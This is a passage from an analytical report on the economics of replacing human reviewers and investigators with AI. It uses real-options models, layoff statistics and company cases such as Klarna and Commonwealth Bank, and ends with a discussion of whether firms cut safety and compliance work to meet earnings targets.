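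These results show that people are bad at deciding when to overrule an AI. But even a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can help by showing where it might be wrong. Suppose the insurer's AI decides 95 percent of claims correctly and a reviewer decides the same claims independently. When they disagree, a senior reviewer makes the final decision and is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Reviewer is right on 85% of claims | Reviewer is right on 70% of claims |
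|---|---|---|
| Claims on which they disagree | 18.5% | 32% |
| Share of the AI's errors this brings to light | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the reviewer always overrules the AI | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the senior settles disagreements | 97.4% | 95.3% |

If the reviewer makes the final decision, the insurer would do better with the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues' findings would suggest. If a senior colleague settles disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, a good reviewer cuts the error rate roughly in half. A reviewer who is out of practice barely reduces it and sends nearly a third of all claims to the senior colleague. An insurer that lets its reviewers' skills fade could therefore find human checking useless, even though it was worthwhile before.

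A second AI could take over the reviewer's part of this job at much lower cost, but it would have to make different mistakes from the first. If both were trained on similar data and misread the same policy clause, they would give the same wrong answer and the senior would never see the claim. Using systems from different vendors might help, though they could still share some errors.

If an AI judged disputed claims better than any person, it could replace the senior too, but the insurer would first have to establish that the AI was better. Appeals and court rulings would reveal some of the valid claims the AI had rejected, but not the claims it had overpaid. To find those, the insurer would need someone who can still judge a claim without the AI.

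## Can the decision be undone, and what is that worth?

An insurer that dismisses its reviewers and later needs their judgment can try to rebuild the team, and some firms have already rehired people they replaced with AI. The decision is therefore seldom final, but undoing it may cost much more than waiting would have. A firm that still has its staff holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make or reverse a business decision later. This right has value when the future is uncertain, but a standard net present value (NPV) calculation omits it.

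### Why a positive NPV is not enough

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that a firm that can postpone an investment but cannot undo it should not always invest as soon as the benefits exceed the cost. An earlier version, McDonald and Siegel (1982), uses the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would do permanent damage, but a government that decides not to build this year can still build next year. The benefits should therefore exceed the costs by some margin before the government builds.

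Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a numerical example of the value of waiting. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now has a net present value (NPV) of $300. Under the ordinary rule of investing whenever NPV is positive, the firm would build now. But waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up has an NPV of $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. Waiting would still be better if the chance of a price rise were 85 percent.

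In McDonald and Siegel's model, the value of the project moves up and down at random all the time. The firm should invest once that value reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+\mu\beta = r$$

Here $I$ is the cost of the project, $\sigma$ is the yearly volatility of its value, $\mu$ is the expected growth of that value, $r$ is the discount rate, and $\beta$ is the positive solution of the second equation. With a volatility of 14 percent, no expected growth and a discount rate of 2 percent, $\beta$ is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

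McDonald and Siegel apply the same analysis to scrapping a project, which is relevant here because dismissing a team is more like closing a factory than building one. According to *Metis AI* (2026), a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to any irreversible commitment that has an uncertain outcome and could be made later.

### The cost of rebuilding a team

Suppose the insurer has 60 fraud investigators who cost 6 million a year, and an AI system that could replace them costs 4 million a year. Replacing them saves 2 million a year, which the insurer receives at the start of each year. There is a 30 percent chance that within a year the AI will prove unable to do the job. The savings would then end, and the insurer would have to rebuild the team for 15 million. If the insurer waits a year, it will learn whether the AI works without dismissing anybody, perhaps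 from a trial or from other insurers' results.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, saving 2 million every year from next year on will be worth 22 million next year. The two choices are therefore worth, in millions:

$$\text{Replace now} = 2 + \frac{0.7 \times 22 - 0.3 \times 15}{1.1} \approx 11.9$$

$$\text{Wait a year} = \frac{0.7 \times 22}{1.1} = 14.0$$

If the AI works, the insurer gets the later savings either way, so they cancel out when one value is subtracted from the other. The insurer should replace the team now only if

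$$S > \frac{p\,R}{1+r}$$

where $S$ is the first year's saving, $p$ the probability of failure and $R$ the cost of rebuilding. Here the saving is 2 million and the right-hand side is about 4.1 million, so the insurer should wait. The answer changes with the probability of failure:

| Chance that the AI fails | Replace now (millions) | Wait a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 30% | 11.9 | 14.0 |
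| 50% | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 70% | −1.5 | 6.0 |

The insurer should replace the team at once if the probability of failure is below about 15 percent. If it is between 15 and 65 percent, replacing the team now has a positive NPV, but waiting is better. A manager who only checks that the NPV is positive could therefore replace people too early without being short-termist.

The rebuilding cost of 15 million comes to 250,000 per investigator, or 250 percent of a year's salary. That is near the top of Jäger and colleagues' range for small German firms, 65 to 278 percent. Waiting is better only if rebuilding costs more than about 7.3 million, or 122 percent of a year's salary per person. Since that threshold is well inside their range, the insurer can't tell from the existing evidence which choice is right.

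Impatience alone hardly matters in this example, because replacing the team now is the better choice only if the discount rate exceeds 125 percent. Even the managers in the earlier models, who discounted at 27 or 33 percent, would wait if they were charged for rebuilding. But a manager who will never be charged for it sees a saving of 2 million and no cost, and so replaces the team at once. This manager may expect to have left by then, or the cost may fall on another department's budget. Owners who want to prevent this should hold back part of the manager's bonus until they know whether the team has to be rebuilt.

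### When failure takes longer to show

A fraud system that misses a new kind of scam may look fine for years. If the AI keeps saving 2 million a year until it fails, and the insurer can learn the truth only when the failure would show, the values change as follows:

| Years until failure shows | Replace now (millions) | Wait until then (millions) | Waiting is better if rebuilding costs more than |
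|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 million |
| 2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 15.4 million |
| 3 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 24.3 million |
| 5 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 44.8 million |

The longer a failure would take to appear, the stronger the case for replacing human judgment with AI now, even for patient owners. Waiting to find out whether the replacement fails means giving up more years of savings, and if the firm acts now, any cost of rebuilding is further off.

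However, the table uses a fixed rebuilding cost of 15 million, and rebuilding probably gets more expensive as the old investigators retire or lose their skills. If failure takes three years to show and rebuilding then costs 30 million, owners would lose about 1.3 million by acting now instead of waiting. A manager who looks only two years ahead would still see a gain of 3.8 million. Short horizons are most harmful in cases like this, where the rebuilding cost comes late and rises in the meantime.

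A failing system may also do damage before anyone notices. If it would let through more than about 6.7 million a year in extra fraud, the expected damage would exceed the yearly saving, and owners should wait until they know whether the system works, however long that takes.

### Deploying, running a pilot or waiting

An insurer that waits learns about AI in general but little about how AI would handle its own cases. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) therefore adds a third choice, a limited pilot, to a two-period model. A firm's earnings from AI depend on how good the AI is and on the firm's capability, such as clean data and staff who can evaluate the AI's output.

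A firm that deploys now pays the full cost and starts earning at once. But its system is built around today's AI and will benefit from only part of next year's improvement, unless the firm pays to rebuild it. A firm that runs a pilot pays a small amount and earns nothing yet, but it becomes more capable. Next year, when it can see how good AI has become, it decides whether to deploy fully. A firm that waits makes the same decision next year, but without having learned anything about its own work from a pilot.

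In Tewari's illustrative example, today's AI has a quality of 1 and full deployment costs 2. The pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's capability from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Expected quality of AI next year | Share of the improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
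| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, every choice becomes more valuable. But the value of deploying now rises by only 0.11 if the early system captures 20 percent of the improvement, while the value of waiting rises by 0.15 and that of the pilot by 0.61. Faster progress can therefore make AI more attractive and still be a reason to delay full deployment. By Tewari's formula, deploying now is the best choice only if the early system captures at least 48 percent of the improvement when the expected quality is 1.8, and at least 73 percent when it is 2.4.

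Greater uncertainty about how good future AI will be, if the average expectation stays the same, also favours running the pilot and waiting, because the firm can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. The pilot still has to teach the firm something that will be useful with next year's AI. In the example, the pilot raises the chance that full deployment will be profitable from about 5 percent to 57 percent. A polished demonstration of one vendor's current model might not raise that chance at all.

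Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses that the author may hold investments whose value these themes could affect. Such an investor would benefit from advice to start pilots early, but less obviously from advice to delay full deployment. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real firms. The model describes what a firm should do, but it leaves out managers' incentives and so doesn't predict what a manager with a yearly bonus will do.

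The main limitation of Tewari's model for decisions to replace people is that it counts the cost of installing the system as unrecoverable but leaves out the loss of staff. An insurer that rents its AI and can easily switch to a newer version would capture most of the improvement. In Tewari's model, that is a reason to deploy at once, but switching versions wouldn't bring back the investigators the insurer had lost.

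Fast progress can even be a reason to replace people sooner. In the rebuilding example, the insurer should replace its investigators now if there is a better than roughly 51 percent chance that next year's AI could fix whatever went wrong at little cost. It would then probably never have to rebuild the team. So fast progress can favour waiting when the AI system would soon be outdated, but acting early when the main risk is losing staff.

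### Keeping some people in practice

The insurer could also replace most of its investigators now and pay 0.5 million for a few to spend the first year working on cases without AI. If the AI fails, these few can train newcomers, so rebuilding the team costs 5 million instead of 15 million. This plan is worth about 14.1 million, slightly more than waiting and 2.2 million more than replacing everyone at once.

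Keeping the few investigators is a kind of insurance, worth its cost only if the AI has more than a 5.5 percent chance of failing. A manager who will not be charged for rebuilding would let them go to save the 0.5 million, however likely the AI is to fail.

Singh and colleagues analyse this trade-off in more detail for workers who are worse at the task than the AI but whom the firm keeps involved as a backup. The effect of a very short horizon is clearest in the one-period version of their model, where the firm doesn't involve workers who are worse than the AI because there is no later period in which their skill could be useful.

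With two periods and no competition for workers, the firm chooses a target level of skill just high enough for the worker to step in. The target depends on how often the AI will fail, not on how good it is when it works. The firm therefore invests less in practice as the AI becomes more reliable, and the drop can be abrupt. In one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples, the AI will fail 35 percent of the time in the second period, and the firm keeps its less skilled workers in practice. By their formulas, the firm would keep no workers in practice if the failure rate fell to 30 percent.

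Meanwhile, it takes more deliberate practice to maintain a skill, because a reliable AI gives people fewer chances to do the work themselves. The share of work that has to go through a worker to keep their skill constant is

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi+\gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\gamma$ the speed at which unused skill erodes and $\phi$ the speed of learning. With the values from the same example ($\gamma$ = 0.3, $\phi$ = 0.5), the share is 57 percent when the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 86 percent when it fails 10 percent of the time. A more reliable AI therefore weakens the firm's reason to pay for practice and makes the practice more expensive.

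Investing less may be right for the owners, since a backup that is rarely needed isn't worth much to them. But in this model, the only consequence of a failure is that the worker does the task instead of the AI for one period. If one rare mistake could affect thousands of claims at once, the backup would be worth more than it seems judging by the failure rate alone.

Some firms already require this kind of practice. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Other employers make people handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. These measures probably cost less than a separate backup team, because the practice is part of ordinary work.

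Liu, in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty*, also uses real options to compare having people do all the work, having AI do all of it, dividing the tasks, and having people improve the AI's output. In this model, less predictable demand makes firms slower to change their approach and makes human involvement more valuable. Having people improve the AI's output performs best, but this result depends on Liu's illustrative numbers, with which human involvement more than triples what the AI earns. Experiments in which people worsened the decisions of an AI that outperformed them give reason to doubt that gains this large are typical.

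### What firms exposed to AI have done

If firms reason this way, uncertainty about AI should make them put off investments they can't reverse. Tewari reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this. Firms whose workforce was more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a widely used AI assistant launched publicly in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the technology and the value of waiting.

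Another possible explanation is that these firms expected AI to hurt their business and saw fewer projects worth funding. If they were only waiting, investment should recover once they know more, but not if their prospects have suffered a lasting decline.

Later figures look more like a recovery. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how exposed firms were to AI in September 2025 and followed their spending over three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. Capital spending grew faster at more exposed firms, while research spending showed no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other firm characteristics. But the studies use different measures of exposure, so the firms that invested more in 2026 may not be the ones that held back after 2022.

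Neither finding shows whether firms waited before replacing people. A firm could postpone a new data centre and dismiss its investigators in the same month. To test the theory on staff, researchers would have to compare teams that are easy to rebuild with those that are not. Firms that value being able to reverse the decision should replace the easily rebuilt teams sooner, even where AI does both jobs equally well.

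### The price of waiting

While the insurer waits, its rivals may be learning how to use AI well. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use ChatGPT Enterprise, describes firms as still working out where AI belongs in their work. It suggests that larger firms, and those that have already invested more in areas such as data and processes, may be better placed to work this out, which could widen the gap between firms. The study measures use of the product, not profit, so it doesn't show how much profit a firm loses by starting late.

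A small cost would change the insurer's decision. Waiting is worth 2.1 million more than replacing the team now, but that advantage would disappear if starting a year late left the insurer 210,000 a year worse off forever. Tewari accounts for competition similarly, subtracting one cost of delay from the value of waiting and a separate one from the value of a pilot.

Competition usually reduces the value of waiting without removing it. If rivals' progress is expected to shrink the value of a project by 5 percent a year, then under McDonald and Siegel's formula with the earlier numbers, a firm should invest once the project is worth 19 percent more than it costs, instead of waiting until it is worth twice its cost. Sometimes a firm can't wait at all, as in Pindyck's example of a market that has room for only one firm and that a competitor is about to enter.

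But firms learn by using AI, and they can use it without dismissing anybody. The insurer could have the AI assess every case for a year while its investigators keep making the decisions. It would forgo the first year's saving of 2 million and pay another 4 million for the AI system, which isn't worthwhile in this example. Running the AI on a tenth of cases would be much cheaper if the vendor charges by use, and the insurer would still learn a good deal about its own data. Learning is therefore a good reason to start using AI early, but a weaker reason to replace people early.

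Keeping the option to go back is also pointless if the firm would never use it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once AI costs less than a person, counting the cost of its risks, a firm should never return to the person. The proof assumes that the AI's cost never rises, that the person's cost stays the same and that switching between them costs almost nothing. If the insurer is sure of all this, it gains nothing by waiting. But its decision about the investigators depends on whether the AI can do the job at all and on the high cost of switching back. The proof leaves out both, and they are two of the main reasons for keeping the option.

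If the replacement fails, the insurer might also be able to hire an outside firm to investigate fraud for less than it would cost to rebuild the team. If the firm would cost less than about 670,000 a year more than the insurer's own team did, the insurer should replace the team now, because the most it could lose is below the 7.3 million at which waiting becomes worthwhile. But such a firm may not be available if many insurers have dismissed their investigators and need help at the same time.

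The option to return to human investigators is worth nothing if the person who controls it refuses to use it. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a real decision to make. A manager who announced the replacement as a success has reason to avoid that decision, because rebuilding the team would mean admitting a mistake and lowering this year's profit. The insurer could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how many missed frauds would trigger a return to human investigators, and by having someone other than that manager count them.

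## What firms that replaced people with AI have reported so far

Some managers have said publicly that they went too far in replacing people with AI, even though managers have reason to avoid admitting such mistakes. A few firms have reversed the decision. There are also surveys and counts of job cuts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the firms themselves or from companies that sell services to them, and little of it covers more than two years after a replacement.

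### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month, it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They cited AI for 142,393 of them (International Business Times, *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026*, 2026), up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

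| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because government employers announced huge cuts in 2025 and 92 percent fewer in 2026. Excluding government, the share still more than tripled. The monthly figures vary so much that they probably depend on a few large announcements. May and November together account for 42 percent of the year's AI total.

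In November, much of the increase came from outside the technology industry. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation, and that the insurer Allstate also plans to reduce staff as part of its AI projects. US insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were linking AI to long-term plans. Although a plan that runs to 2030 doesn't look like an attempt to rescue one quarter's profit, an executive can announce it now and leave before the results are known.

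An employer's stated reason for a job cut may not be the real one. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the Challenger count, which relies on stated reasons, doesn't independently measure what caused each cut. Some employers use AI as a pretext, and others cut staff to pay for it. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. The count also doesn't distinguish claims reviewers from people who pack boxes, so it can't show how much judgment firms have handed over to AI.

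Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that this leaves out replacements made through hiring freezes or by letting teams shrink as people leave. Challenger's total from 2023 to October 2026 is about 193,000. The two counts are fairly close, but both rely on what companies announce, so they would share any errors in those announcements.

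Firms are also shrinking for reasons largely unrelated to AI. S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* (2026) found that 83 percent of the 1,200 large companies in one of its global share indices had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI cannot be the only cause. With so many companies shrinking, some would have cited AI as the reason even if it had changed little about their work.

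### Cutting before the AI delivers

Many firms have made staffing decisions based on what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Economic Maturity for Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries in December 2025. Only 2 percent of the organisations had made large staff cuts because of AI they were already using. Nearly 90 percent had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of later gains, according to the press release.

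Scaled Agile, which sells methods for organising work, sponsors the survey's publisher, the Return on AI Institute. According to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*, Scaled Agile presents the results as a problem with companies' operating models, the kind of problem it offers to solve. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the report's advice, but it doesn't explain why executives would say they had acted on a forecast.

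Other surveys have found far fewer job cuts. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but a year later only 14 percent reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. For the following year, 39 percent expect a reduction. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 17 percent will see one. Investing in AI is much more common. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), a survey of finance executives, found that nearly 60 percent of firms invested in AI in 2025 and 80 percent planned to in 2026.

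McKinsey's result suggests that managers expect AI to replace people sooner than it will. It also shows that most of them did not dismiss people because of that expectation, and expecting too much of AI does little harm if managers wait for results before acting.

A manager who cuts staff today because AI should be able to do the work next year is looking further ahead than one who waits. But the same decision also suits a manager who cares only about this year's profit, because the firm saves the wages immediately, whether or not AI later does the work. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey can't distinguish between these two motives.

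Freezing hiring is much easier to reverse than dismissing a team. An insurer that stops hiring for a year still has its experienced reviewers, and it can start hiring again if the AI performs poorly. But if the freeze lasts too long, nobody will be ready to take over when the current reviewers retire.

### Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Ford

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August, the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said that its assessment had overlooked relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant.

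This reversal was easy because it came within weeks, before the bank had lost the staff. The bank had misjudged how much work there was, which it could have checked against its own call records. The voice bot's abilities had little to do with the reversal.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in cutting customer service costs, according to People Matters. He later said at a conference in London that customers should be able to reach a person when they needed one. Klarna began recruiting human agents again but kept the AI assistant.

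Klarna is the best candidate for short-termism among these cases because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Owners who are about to sell have a reason to show low costs, like the manager in Stein's model. But Siemiatkowski made the admission in May 2025, before Klarna listed in September, and someone trying to hide the damage until the sale would have waited.

Ford's executives said the company had relied too much on automated quality systems. Press accounts tend to imply a broader admission, with headlines about rehired workers. Some of Ford's roughly 350 veteran engineers were hired or promoted rather than rehired, so that number is not a count of people AI had replaced.

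Ford has since risen in the industry's quality rankings. The engineers may well have helped, but simpler models, better suppliers or a bad year for its rivals could also explain the rise, and nobody has separated these causes. The case does show that a firm can recover some lost judgment while experienced people are still available to hire.

### Replacements that seem to have worked

Travelers comes closest to a case of successful replacement. Five months after reporting the cuts in its claims call centres, the insurer launched its AI voice assistant nationwide, which it probably would not have done if the earlier automation had gone badly. However, the accounts come from Travelers and its supplier, they cover only months, and the work required little judgment.

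Call centres may be a good place to replace people with AI. The research and advisory firm Gartner says in *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* that redesigning work around AI typically reduces headcount by up to 10 percent, but by up to 50 percent in exceptional cases, such as highly automated contact centres with strong operational metrics. Call centre managers can see every day how long customers wait and how many call back, so they can stop a failing replacement early.

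The well-known reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were both in customer service, where customers notice failures at once. Customers seldom notice a bad decision in claims review or underwriting, so the lack of well-known reversals in those areas is weak evidence that replacement is going well.

News coverage probably makes failure look more common than it is. Suppose 100 firms replace a team with AI and 20 come to regret it. If newspapers report half of the regrets but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes, and might conclude that about 70 percent of replacements fail when the true figure is 20 percent. Coverage could also understate failure, because many firms would rather hire people back without announcing it, as Forrester expects them to.

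### Surveys of regret

Surveys should avoid this problem because they also reach firms that never made the news. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* cites two. Orgvue published the first, a survey of 1,000 business leaders, in April 2025. Of the businesses that had laid people off because of AI, 55 percent admitted to wrong decisions about staffing. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if employers believe they plan badly. The answer is also vague, since a wrong decision could mean dismissing too many people, dismissing the wrong ones or keeping some the firm didn't need.

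The other survey, by the outplacement firm Careerminds, covered 600 HR leaders who had made AI-driven layoffs in the 12 months to February 2026. Only 8.4 percent, about 50 people, said that the restructuring had delivered as promised. Some of the other restructurings may still have been worthwhile, since one that saved 80 percent of what the firm expected would have fallen short of its promise but could still have been worth doing. Because Careerminds surveyed only HR leaders who had made such layoffs, the survey does not show how common the layoffs are.

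Gartner surveyed 350 executives and compared firms by how much they had cut their workforces. NJBIZ's *AI workforce cuts fail to boost returns, Gartner study finds* reports that 80 percent of companies deploying AI had made cuts, but that returns were no better for it and were similar whatever the size of the cut. This comparison is more informative than asking managers whether they regret the cuts, because it doesn't rely on them admitting a mistake. But firms choose how much to cut, and if struggling firms cut the most, similar returns could mean that the cuts helped them catch up.

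Surveys also differ on how many firms have cut staff, with estimates ranging from 14 percent (McKinsey) to 80 percent (Gartner). Gartner's figure covers only companies deploying AI and includes any staff reduction, whereas McKinsey asked about reductions due to AI. Neither figure should be taken to represent firms in general. The same caution applies to surveys of AI's benefits. People Matters reports that 56 percent of the 4,454 chief executives in a PwC survey had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, but according to ERP Today, 90 percent of organisations in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey reported at least moderate value from it.

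### Why early regret points to optimism

The record so far fits over-optimism better than short-termism. A short-termist replacement should look good at first, as the insurer's does for two years, but most of the reported failures came much sooner. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, Siemiatkowski acknowledged problems about 15 months after Klarna announced its savings, and Careerminds found widespread disappointment over layoffs that were at most a year or so old. A manager with a yearly bonus would have wanted to avoid failures like these. If Gartner is right that cuts don't raise returns, short-termist managers aren't even getting the early gain they are supposed to put ahead of the future.

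Ford is a partial exception. A design fault may cost a carmaker little until customers have driven the car for some time, so a manager could save on engineers and leave before the repair bills arrived. Ford's executives, however, said they had misjudged the technology, and nobody outside the company can check whether that was the whole reason.

Managers could also have had a very short horizon and cared only about how investors would react to the announcement. But share prices have barely moved on average, so these managers would have been too optimistic about investors, and optimism would still be part of the explanation.

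If short-termism led firms to replace people with AI, most of the resulting losses would still be ahead. Two-thirds of the job cuts that US employers have attributed to AI since 2023 date from 2026. For a firm that dismissed people in May 2026, the record month for such cuts, the third year begins in May 2028. A low number of reversals before then would not show that the replacements were sound, and the reversals so far have come where the damage was easiest to see.

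AI has improved a great deal since many of these decisions. Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024, and a 2026 system might handle the conversations that went wrong. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a replacement made today will fail because the AI isn't good enough. They are more useful for understanding mistakes that better AI doesn't prevent, such as Commonwealth Bank's misjudgment of its own workload.

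### How to tell short horizons from optimism

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart if they knew when each firm decided to replace people, what its managers expected and when those managers were due to leave.

| What researchers could observe | If horizons are too short | If managers expect too much of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of replacements | More of them just before yearly earnings targets, share sales or planned departures | No link to these dates |
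| Internal forecasts for year 3 onwards | Missing, or known to be bad | Present, but too favourable |
| When failures appear | Mostly after the manager's bonus period | At any time, including the first months |
| Response to failures at other firms | Little change | Fewer or slower replacements |

A modest sample would be enough for the timing test. The test would cover executives who serve for five years and retire on a date fixed in advance. If they replaced people without regard to that date, a fifth of those decisions would fall in the final year. Among 200 decisions, that would be 40, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 51. The fixed date matters because a board may dismiss an executive when the firm is doing badly, which is also when the firm is most likely to cut staff.

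Researchers could test whether decisions to replace people with AI cluster before an earnings target by using the near-miss method from the buyback study, after subtracting AI savings from each firm's profit. They would also have to use the date of each decision. The monthly Challenger figures are unsuitable because they combine immediate cuts with plans that run to 2030.

Internal forecasts would be the most direct evidence, but they are the hardest to get. If the paper that went to the insurer's board stopped at year 2, the directors could ask why. If it covered all six years but underestimated the later losses, the manager had looked far enough ahead but made a mistake. A firm could easily keep such papers and compare them with the results. Davenport and Srinivasan found that 85 percent of firms that formally report the value of their AI to boards or investors said they were getting high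 value from it, compared with 15 percent of firms that don't measure it at all. Firms with good results may be more eager to report them, so the gap doesn't show that measuring improves decisions. But without a record of what the manager expected, a board can't easily tell whether a bad decision came from a forecasting mistake or from an incentive to favor short-term results.

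## Are safety, quality control and compliance cut first?

Safety, quality control and compliance teams are hard to judge by results because they mainly prevent accidents, recalls and fines, and no one can observe the ones they prevented. A manager who cuts such a team can report the saving at once, but years may pass before anyone can tell whether the cut was a mistake. Managers who want to meet a target without visible harm therefore have reason to cut these teams first. People who check an AI's decisions do similar work, so their jobs may be just as likely to be cut.

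### Why a useful check can look like waste

Suppose the insurer pays 1 million a year for a compliance check that prevents a 5 percent yearly chance of a 40 million loss, such as a fine for rejecting valid claims. The check prevents an average loss of 2 million a year, twice what it costs. If the insurer drops it, the owners can expect the following:

| | Chance in any year | Result compared with keeping the check |
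|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 95% | +1 million |
| The loss occurs | 5% | −39 million |
| Average | | −1 million |

Dropping the check costs the owners an average of 1 million a year, but it looks like the right decision in 19 years out of 20. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 86 percent over three years and still 60 percent over ten.

A short horizon doesn't fully explain why a manager would drop the check. The risk of a fine begins at once, so even a manager who looked only one year ahead would keep the check if they bore the whole loss. But managers rarely bear the whole loss. Suppose the manager gets a bonus of 10,000 every year for the saving and would lose 100,000 in pay if the fine came. With a 5% chance of a fine each year, dropping the check earns the manager 5,000 a year on average. To deter the manager, the fine would have to cost them more than 200,000.

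Time horizons matter more if the fine comes three years after the violation. A manager with a two-year horizon counts only the saving from cutting the check. Owners who discount at 10 percent value the prevented loss at about 1.5 million a year and would keep the check.

Experience is also a poor guide to whether a check is worth keeping. Years without a loss while the check is in place are weak evidence, since the check may have prevented losses. Suppose the insurer drops it, and the annual risk of a loss is equally likely to be 5 percent or 2 percent. At 2 percent, the check would cost more than it prevents. After ten years without a loss, there is still a 42 percent chance that the risk is 5 percent, and the check is still worth more than it costs. An honest manager could easily look at those ten years and wrongly conclude that the check wasn't worth its cost.

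### Injuries and pollution at companies that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for signs of safety cuts in the injury records of stores and factories at 868 US companies from 2002 to 2011. Companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had an injury rate about 12 percent higher than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at the first group of companies, compared with one in 27 at the others.

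*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) suggests two reasons why injuries were higher at companies that just met earnings forecasts. Among these companies, injuries were higher where discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision, had fallen. They were also higher where each employee produced more, probably because people worked faster or longer. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

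The main doubt is that companies don't narrowly beat a forecast at random. A rush of orders could both raise profit to the target and cause more injuries. If so, companies that beat forecasts comfortably should also have many injuries, but they are in the group with the lower injury rate. Still, nobody observed managers cutting safety, and faster work can cause injuries even when the safety team is intact.

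Pollution follows a similar pattern. Researchers using US Environmental Protection Agency data on about 400 toxic chemicals found that companies released roughly 15 percent more in years when they met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Their example is the chipmaker Texas Instruments, which just met its forecast in 2009 and released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride that year. They estimate that leaving that amount untreated would have added about 10 cents to pre-tax earnings per share. A plant can switch off the equipment that removes this chemical and switch it back on later.

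The companies did not release more sulphur dioxide, which the US authorities monitor in real time. Companies report their releases of the other chemicals themselves, months later. This difference is some of the best evidence that managers cut where nobody will notice soon. Smith School of Business' *Profit vs Planet* describes a study of China by Michael Welker, Ning Zhang and colleagues that did link earnings pressure to sulphur dioxide emissions, but only at companies that the central government controls. Local inspectors may find it hard to enforce the rules against these companies.

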